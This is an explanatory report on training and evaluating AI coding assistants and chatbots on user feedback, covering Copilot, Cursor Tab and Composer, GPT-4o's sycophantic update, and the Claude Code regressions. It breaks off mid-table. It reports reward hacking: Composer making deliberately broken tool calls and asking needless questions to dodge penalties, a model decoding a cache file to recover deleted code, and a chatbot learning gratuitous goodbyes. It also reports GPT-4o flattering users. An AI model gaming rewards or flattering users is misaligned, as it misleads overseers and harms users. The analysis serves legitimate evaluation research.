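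Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity, at 0.24. Persistence correlated less strongly, which surprised the researchers. The later journal version, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, suggests that a rough draft the programmer rewrites may be more useful than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings (0.24 squared). People who accept more suggestions tend to feel more productive, but this comparison between users doesn't show that a new version with a higher acceptance rate would make the same people more productive. Acceptance rate also changes when the product stays the same. For example, users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Ziegler and colleagues recommended acceptance rate for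 coarse monitoring, together with other metrics.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, published in October 2025, the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions.

Copilot can raise its acceptance rate by making shorter suggestions, without writing better code. Suppose it is writing a five-line function, and each line has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, independently of the others. If it suggests the whole function at once, all five lines are right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If it suggests one line at a time, the programmer accepts 90% of the suggestions but has to stop and check the code five times.

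Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, tested whether a model trained on users' reactions would come to prefer short suggestions. They trained it on Copilot logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft to predict whether a suggestion would be accepted. They then took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and had the model pick the piece a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the model could already see at least one line of the solution, it picked a piece from the first fifth of the full text for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems it picked a single token, often no more than a word. The bias may come partly from the training data, since Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions.

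A company can also raise the acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. In the same study, Mozannar and colleagues calculated the effect of hiding Copilot suggestions that a programmer would probably reject. Out of 1,000 suggestions, programmers had accepted 225. The filter could hide 529 and be right about 91.3% of them, so it would also hide 46 that the programmer would have accepted. That leaves 179 accepted out of 471, which raises the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 38%. (The paper gives 45.6% and calls it a probable overestimate.) Programmers would have far fewer bad suggestions to read, but they would also lose a fifth of the good ones, which the acceptance rate would not show.

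GitHub now also tracks accepted-and-retained characters, a measure of how much suggested text stays in the code. It combines this with the acceptance rate, latency, and the share of opportunities at which Copilot shows a suggestion. The model it released in October 2025 raised retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, and cut latency by 35%. A model that offered only safe fragments would be unlikely to raise retained characters this much.

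Rewarding longer suggestions causes problems too. During training, an early version of the new model learned to write overly long completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

### Cursor Tab's reward for staying silent

Cursor's completion tool, Tab, predicts the user's next edit every time the user types a character or moves the cursor, which amounts to more than 400 million requests a day. Often the code doesn't indicate what the user will do next, and in those cases even a perfect model should suggest nothing.

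One solution is a separate filter, like the one Mozannar and colleagues studied. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Cursor trained the Tab model itself to hold back. They illustrate the idea with a simple reward:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tab shows a suggestion and the user accepts it | +0.75 |
| Tab shows a suggestion and the user rejects it | −0.25 |
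| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is greater than 0, the reward for showing nothing, only when p > 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so Tab should show it, while one with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so Tab should not. In general, if the reward is a for acceptance and −b for rejection, the break-even probability is b/(a + b), so Cursor can adjust how often Tab makes suggestions by changing a and b.

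This rule is safer than rewarding the acceptance rate itself. A model that maximised the rate would show only the few suggestions most likely to be accepted. Under Cursor's rule, every suggestion above the break-even point adds to the total reward, so the model loses reward by withholding those suggestions. Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

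The right break-even point depends on the user's time. Mozannar and colleagues show that a suggestion can save time only if p exceeds

(time to check it + time spent waiting) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit an accepted suggestion)

If a suggestion appears without a wait, takes 3 seconds to check and 2 to edit, and would take 14 seconds to write by hand, the threshold is 3/(14 − 2), or 25%. The threshold should be higher for a programmer who is deep in thought, because an interruption is more disruptive. GitHub's users disagreed about its edit predictions, with some complaining that they were too eager and others asking for them to be more assertive.

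Cursor has to collect new reactions after every update, because the logs show only how users responded to the old model's suggestions. In 2025, releasing a new version and gathering the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Even fresh data don't show whether a user would have accepted a suggestion when Tab made none. The training algorithm therefore needs some randomness in the model's behaviour, so that Tab occasionally makes a suggestion it would otherwise withhold.

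The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). GitHub has published similar figures for three 2025 releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature much like Tab. The last column below assumes that the percentages are relative changes and that each model had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions.

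| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1.1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

Of the three Copilot releases, only April's gave users many more suggestions they wanted. Judged by acceptance rate alone, it would look like the weakest and November's like the best.

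Making fewer suggestions could also account for nearly all of the rise in Tab's acceptance rate. If Cursor had kept the old model and removed 21% of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27% (1/0.79 = 1.27). The new model may therefore be little better than the old one at predicting code. Users still benefit from having fewer bad suggestions to read. With an old acceptance rate of 25%, for example, the number of rejected suggestions would fall by about 28%.

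Acceptance and rejection also don't show what a model should have written. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a completion model at the Chinese technology company Tencent on the code that users eventually left in place. Their system records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the user has moved on, and treats whatever is then between the two as the correct answer. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. This gain is more convincing because the training did not reward acceptance directly. However, another model first shortened each answer to a piece that a user could check in seconds, so shorter suggestions may explain part of the increase.

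### Composer's five-hour training cycle

Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding sessions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real sessions.

Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model to increase those rewards. It then runs the new checkpoint through its offline evaluations, including CursorBench, and releases it if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. As with Tab, speed matters because reactions to an old version become less informative once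 the model has changed.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups from users | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, and the first is much larger than the 0.3% gain in code retention that Cursor measured for semantic search. As with that test, Cursor has not published sample sizes or confidence intervals.

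The first two measures are also close to the reactions that Cursor uses for training. Their improvement shows that training improved what it targeted, but it is weaker evidence that the agent does better work, because a model exploiting the reward could produce the same numbers.

Testing a model on something other than user reactions gives more convincing evidence that it has improved. Alibaba's Qwen team ran such a test in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), training a coding model on users' positive and negative comments and then having it solve fixed tasks. The model solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained without the feedback. On a private benchmark, its score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Training on user reactions can therefore improve the code a model writes, though Cursor's results don't show how much it improved Composer's.

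The drop in latency needs a similar check, since an agent can save time by doing less. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe a model they trained for Cognition, the company that makes Devin, to find bugs in new code. They recorded how long early users waited before switching to something else, and penalised slow answers according to the share of users who would already have left. When they trained for accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to become extremely fast but miss real bugs. It did better when they trained it for accuracy first and added the speed penalty in a short second phase.

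### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor's post describes two reward hacks that Composer learned from real sessions. The first arose because Cursor dropped examples from training when Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a negative reward.

A simplified reward shows why this paid off. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds with probability p. A real attempt then earns on average

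p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A broken call is discarded and counts as 0. At p = 0.8, an attempt has an expected reward of 0.6, so the model should try. At p = 0.2, the expected reward is −0.6, so a broken call is better. The same is true whenever p < 0.5, and the model therefore learns to give up on tasks it will probably fail.

A model can learn a behaviour from examples that are never used to train it. On a hard task, training keeps making failed attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 100%, so actions that aren't penalized in training become more likely. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

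Cursor fixed the problem by including broken tool calls as negative examples. In the simplified version, a broken call now gets −1, so a real attempt is better whenever p is above zero.

This fix weakens as tasks get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that one bad call among hundreds barely changes the reward for the whole task. For that model, released in May 2026, Cursor added a more targeted method. Where the model called a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools and checks how the hint changes the model's choice. It then trains the model to make the better choice without the hint.

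In the second hack, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A question therefore earned 0, like a discarded tool call, while a difficult edit earned less than 0 on average. Cursor found that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if it had not intervened.

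Tab's reward also gives 0 for making no suggestion, which works as intended because the programmer can just keep typing. But if an agent does nothing when asked to fix a bug, the user still has the bug.

Some requests are ambiguous, and an agent that never asks questions will make unwanted changes, so Cursor could not simply penalise every question. It altered the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but has not published the new formula. One possible approach is to subtract a small amount c from the reward for each question. Asking then beats editing only if 2p − 1 < −c, or p < (1 − c)/2. With c = 0.4, the model would ask only when an edit had less than a 30% chance of success. A better reward would also credit a question for the improvement its answer makes possible, but that is harder to measure.

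This hack can also make code retention look better. Suppose users make 100 requests and the agent responds to each with one edit. Users keep 90% of the edits on the 80 easy requests and 40% on the 20 hard ones, so they keep 72 + 8 = 80 edits, a retention rate of 80%. If the agent asks questions instead of editing on the hard requests, users keep 72 of 80 edits. Retention rises to 90%, although users end up with fewer useful edits. A company that trains on retention therefore needs a guardrail metric for how often the agent edits.

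### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on real use gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward formula can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack helps developers find a flaw in the training system.

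An agent that deletes a failing test may satisfy an automatic grader, but a user whose program still crashes will probably complain.

However, Jackson and colleagues equate a higher reward with a better model only when the reward captures what users want. Both of Composer's hacks occurred because its reward did not. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor had thrown away those examples, so their annoyance never affected the model's training. Cursor says it caught the needless questions "through monitoring", which meant watching a number that was not part of the reward, and does not mention complaints.

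Monitoring also works in simulations. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor deleted features from codebases and had the model rebuild them. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). Cursor discovered this with monitoring tools, without any users.

An experiment at Meta provides stronger evidence that users can fail to expose a hack. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn more of the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users can add to its messages. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the most heavily trained version received 28% more Love reactions. It also said goodbye for no reason, in some conversations at every turn, and the word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%. Training had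 linked farewells with reward because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The chatbot's helpfulness score on an offline test fell by 16%.

Most of the extra hearts probably came from the chatbot's more cheerful tone. The problem did not show up in the live metric, and the researchers found the farewells by reading conversations. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so users puzzled by a sudden goodbye had almost no effect on the result.

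Coding agents get more feedback than that, but most of it is still neutral. The Qwen Team classified users' replies in a dataset of 535,737 rounds of conversation with coding assistants as 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. It separately judged whether criticisms were fair, since users sometimes reject work that followed their instructions. Penalizing the model for every complaint would teach it to avoid correct work that users dislike.

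Timing also limits which flaws user reactions can reveal. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. By the time someone finds a security hole in the edit, the model has usually received its reward, and Cursor may have released dozens of new checkpoints.

Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose the share of requests on which Composer makes an edit falls by 0.5% with each checkpoint. No single drop would look alarming, but after 30 checkpoints, or about a week at full speed, the share would be 14% lower. A company has to compare new checkpoints with one from weeks earlier to notice this.

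Cursor expects Composer to eventually work for hours at a time. Users will then react less often, but to a finished result, which should make each reaction more informative. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such sparse feedback to train a critic, a model that judges an agent's work. It learns from 24 features of the agent's behaviour and, where available, from what users did with the result. It can score every session, including those where the user never responded. But the critic's score is another proxy, and an agent trained on it could learn to exploit the critic's mistakes.

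## The A/B test that favoured a flattering version of GPT-4o

Cursor noticed Composer's needless questions because it tracked a metric that training did not reward. OpenAI had no such metric for flattery in April 2025, when it released a new version of GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which is a chatbot, not an agent. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' ratings and tested it on users' reactions. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

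According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation). On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

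### The checks before release

OpenAI had tested the update in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked with the model | Some thought it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
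| Small A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The A/B test used three kinds of signal. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. Some saw two answers side by side and chose the one they preferred. OpenAI also compared usage patterns, such as how often people came back.

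*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company weighed these results. Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one of these versions, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

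Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to a few experts' impressions.

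ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately after the release. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. The A/B test may still have been right about what users preferred, because people who complain online are not a random sample, and the average user may well have liked HH. A compliment is also more convincing to someone who doesn't know that everyone else is getting it, and users could only compare responses after the release.

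The test also does not show that flattery was the reason users liked HH, because the update changed the chatbot's memory and gave it fresher data too. An A/B test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between two versions, and OpenAI has not published the size of that effect or how much of it came from each change.

### The same bias in training and testing

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that this reward and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

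The A/B test used thumbs ratings again. Suppose 70% of the people who rate a frank answer approve of it, and 75% approve if the same answer opens with a compliment. Training on ratings teaches the model to add the compliment, and an A/B test on ratings then shows a gain of five percentage points, although the rest of the answer hasn't changed. As in Cursor's A/B test of Composer, such a gain shows mainly that training improved the measure it rewarded.

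Choosing among several candidates makes this worse. If versions differ in how much they flatter and approval rises with flattery, the version with the highest approval will tend to be one of the most flattering. User approval had shaped HH twice, first in training and then in its selection over the other candidates.

The side-by-side choices and return rates could not correct the error, because they also depend on what users like. The expert testers were in a better position to catch it, because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and judged its answers by that standard.

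### Why users approve of answers that don't help them

Users usually give a thumbs rating within seconds, before they have acted on the answer. Someone with a bad business plan can give a thumbs up to a chatbot that praises the plan, then lose money on it the next year, when no one will connect the loss with the rating.

The few people who rate answers also differ from typical users. A larger share of them may enjoy praise or be annoyed by disagreement, and a company that trains on ratings learns mostly from these raters.

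The worst harm also falls on very few users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In 0.076% of them (about one in 1,300), they found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot. If all those users had pressed thumbs-down, the overall approval rate would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

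Such users may even raise the approval rate. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Some people regretted following the chatbot's advice, including a group who had sent partners or relatives messages that it wrote for them. But most of those who had acted on a false belief still held it, so they had no reason to give a bad rating.

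Return rates cover a longer period than thumbs ratings, and Bing relied on a similar metric. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company tracks whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return to a chatbot for companionship or reassurance, which are rarely reasons to use a search engine.

OpenAI had some evidence of this problem. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the finding doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but a company still can't treat a rise in daily use as proof that its users are better off.

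### Experiments with flattering and frank chatbots

Researchers have since run controlled experiments to test whether people prefer flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined a dispute in which others had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

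Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the imagined disputes and the live chats, flattery also raised their stated intention to return by 13%. Yet after the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Half of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with three quarters of the others.

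The flattering chatbot would have won an A/B test here too if the test had used only ratings and return rates. But the experiments compared approval with disapproval, with no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from people disliking disapproval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objective advice.

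In a separate experiment with 1,364 people, those assigned to a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the flattering version felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than users of the neutral version did. They were also less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is small, and the participants did not spend less time with others. But a chatbot company would not find it in its usage logs, because it occurs when people are not using the product.

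Users do not always prefer a more flattering model. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and randomly assigned 200 people to discuss political questions with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the version told to put accuracy first 0.64 points lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust than the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. By the end, the accuracy-first version was still right on 81.9% of questions, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model. Versions told to flatter were even less accurate, but people did not rate them higher than the ordinary model.

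Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even found that extra flattery can put users off. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants found the ordinary chatbot more useful and more enjoyable than one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot already favoured whatever the user was inclined to do, giving 63% more arguments for it than against it. Even so, among people who initially leaned in opposite directions, those who used it ended up closer together than those who decided without a chatbot, probably because it also told them things they hadn't considered.

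These results are consistent if today's ordinary models already flatter about as much as most people like. A company would then risk lower ratings by making such a model franker, and would gain little or nothing by making it more flattering. The topic probably matters too, because people discussing a quarrel with a partner want support more than people forecasting share prices do, and ChatGPT's users ask both kinds of question.

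### What OpenAI changed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may not be enough, because people in the three-week experiment continued to rate the flattering chatbot as more helpful and felt increasingly understood by it.

In a fuller account published on May 2, 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when A/B results look good, relying on staff's impressions if necessary. Under that rule, the Model Behavior team's objections could have stopped HH's release.

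OpenAI followed the first of these promises with its next major model. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports a sycophancy score on fixed prompts of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, a measurement the April test had lacked. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

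OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader, or a similar one, produced the test results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid the phrases that the grader scores as flattery. OpenAI has not said how closely the training and test graders were related. A separate check, such as human ratings of a sample of answers, would show whether the improvement is real.

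The system card gives no example of a launch that staff's impressions delayed or stopped, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the harder promise. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, it had reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations with people in distress by 65 to 80% and added new evaluation sets.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure, and some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

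The rollback was also a compromise. It restored GG, a late-March version whose gains in maths, science and coding OpenAI wanted to keep. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. A company that only checks a new version against the previous one can miss a fault they share.

### Measuring flattery in real conversations

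A company has to measure the behaviour itself to find such a fault. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) does this for Claude. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations, kept one per user and picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used a language model to judge whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

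It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, out of 0.09). Claude was also sycophantic more often when the user pushed back, in 18% of those conversations.

Unlike a thumbs rating, this metric doesn't improve when users enjoy the flattery, and it includes people who never rate anything. Adding it to the A/B test of HH as a guardrail metric would also have taken little work. If 9% of the old version's conversations were sycophantic, detecting a rise to 12% would take about 1,500 conversations per version by the usual rule of thumb, a tiny sample for a product that had 500 million weekly users.

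The metric also has weaknesses. The grader was another Claude model, and Anthropic checked only a small subset of its judgements by hand. A transcript can't show whether the user's partner was in the wrong, so the grader has to guess when agreement is justified. A chatbot could also get a perfect score without being helpful, by disagreeing with everyone.

Anthropic used what it had learned to build training scenarios for its next models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. It tested the new models offline by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. This is a hard test, but it doesn't measure how often the new models flatter users in ordinary use. OpenAI did measure that for GPT-5, though it published only the percentage reduction. The two companies used different graders on different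 conversations, so we can't tell from their figures whose model flatters more.

### From chatbots to agents

Much of this harm occurs when people ask a chatbot for personal advice. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found that about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Code also gives a company evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion or the agent's tone, such as whether tests pass.

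User approval is also an unreliable measure when the user can't judge the work. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 people new to the subject solved technical problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most could not tell the two apart. One participant rated a chatbot unreliable because it blamed overfitting (a model fitting its training data too closely), which the participant did not believe was the cause.

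A coding agent can earn approval in the same way by accepting a user's wrong diagnosis. If a developer insists that a bug is in the login page, an agent that rewrites the login page may get a friendlier reply than one that correctly says the fault is in the database. Metrics based on the developer's next message or on whether the new code stays for an hour would favour the first agent until the bug reappears. CursorBench tests for this offline. A company could also look for it in live sessions by comparing the user's first diagnosis with the location of the eventual fix.

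## The Claude Code regressions of March and April 2026

OpenAI saw within a weekend that its new version of GPT-4o was misbehaving, but Anthropic took far longer to find out why its coding agent, Claude Code, got worse in the spring of 2026. Users started to complain in early March, and Anthropic published its postmortem (a report on the causes of a failure) on April 23. The postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three separate changes in the product around the models. The models had not changed, and customers who called them directly through Anthropic's programming interface were not affected.

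| Change | In effect | Sessions exposed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, where the user kept the default | Anthropic restored the high default |
| Caching bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, after a break of more than an hour | Anthropic corrected the code |
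| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Anthropic removed the limits |

Anthropic has not published how many users or sessions each change affected.

### Shorter waits and worse work

Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers or uses a tool, and the effort setting controls how much it reasons. More reasoning generally gives better work, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users then found that the model occasionally thought so long that the program seemed frozen.

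In Anthropic's tests, medium effort did slightly worse than high effort on most tasks but was much faster and avoided the longest waits. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on the programmers' forum Hacker News that it was a "sweet spot" for most users. But soon after the change, users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent.

The tests and the complaints could both be right. Lower effort saves a user time only if

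minutes saved per task > extra failure rate × minutes to repair a failure

Suppose medium effort saves one minute on a simple edit but raises the failure rate by one percentage point, and each failure takes 20 minutes to repair. The extra repairs take 0.2 minutes on average, so the user saves 0.8 minutes overall. On a difficult change to a large codebase, medium effort might save three minutes but raise the failure rate by 10 points, with each failure taking an hour to repair. The extra repairs then take six minutes on average, so the user loses three minutes overall. If enough tasks are simple, medium effort saves time on average across all tasks, but people with difficult tasks still have good reason to complain.

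Usage data could have misled Anthropic here as well. After the first complaints, it added notices at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. That doesn't show that they preferred it, since many people never change a default. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that Pro subscribers using the desktop app couldn't change the setting.

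In its postmortem, Anthropic says it returned to high effort on April 7, but VentureBeat reports that the public changelog for that day mentions only business customers and people paying by usage. Individual subscribers may therefore have stayed on medium effort after that date.

### A bug that needed an hour's break

Each time a user sends a message, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation again, including the model's earlier reasoning. To make this cheaper, Anthropic keeps a processed copy of the conversation in a cache. It deletes the copy after a period of inactivity, so the first message after a long break is slow and expensive.

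On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce that cost by having Claude Code delete the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it instead deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. Claude could still see which files it had edited, but not its reasons for editing them. It repeated itself, forgot decisions and chose odd tools. The deletions also meant that later requests no longer matched the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

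The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and internal use by Anthropic staff. A test that starts a fresh session and finishes within an hour can't trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to detect. One changed message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff didn't see it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

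Whether users encountered this bug depended on how they worked. Someone who started a new session for every task would never have seen it. The software developer Simon Willison, by contrast, had eleven old sessions open when the postmortem appeared, after closing dozens more that week. Willison (2026) estimates that he sends more prompts in old sessions than in new ones.

### The word limit and the 3% drop

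Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. To prepare for the model's release, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the instruction went live with the model on April 16.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the word limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic had noted that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so the limit may have cut text that the model used to reason.

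When a company runs many evaluations, one score may fall by chance. A similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic has not published the evaluation's name or size. A drop this small is also easy to miss. By the usual rule of thumb, reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,800 attempts per version, though fewer are needed if both versions attempt the same tasks.

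### How an average hides a regression

Averaging over all sessions hides faults that affect only some of them, just as it made Cursor's semantic search look unimportant. If a fault lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points in a tenth of sessions, the overall rate falls by only 1 point.

In an A/B test, detecting a one-point fall from 80% takes about 25,600 sessions per group, while detecting a 10-point fall takes about 256. A 10-point fall in a tenth of sessions lowers the overall rate by only one point. A company could detect it with a tenth of the traffic, about 2,560 sessions per group, by comparing the affected tenth separately, but only if it already knew which sessions those were.

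Those numbers apply only to two randomly assigned groups. If a company gives a change to everyone at once, it can only compare this week with last week, and the average also moves for other reasons. A new model may attract people with harder problems, or a large customer may start a migration project. If these other changes shift the weekly average by a point or two, the company won't be able to distinguish a one-point regression from them, however many sessions it records.

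Overlapping faults make the average even harder to interpret. The next table uses Anthropic's dates with invented effects and assumes a normal success rate of 80%. Lower effort lowers the success rate by 2 points in half of all sessions, the caching bug lowers it by 10 points in a tenth of sessions, and the word limit lowers it by 1 point in every session.

| Period | Average of all sessions | High effort, no long breaks | Default effort, resumed after a break |
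|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
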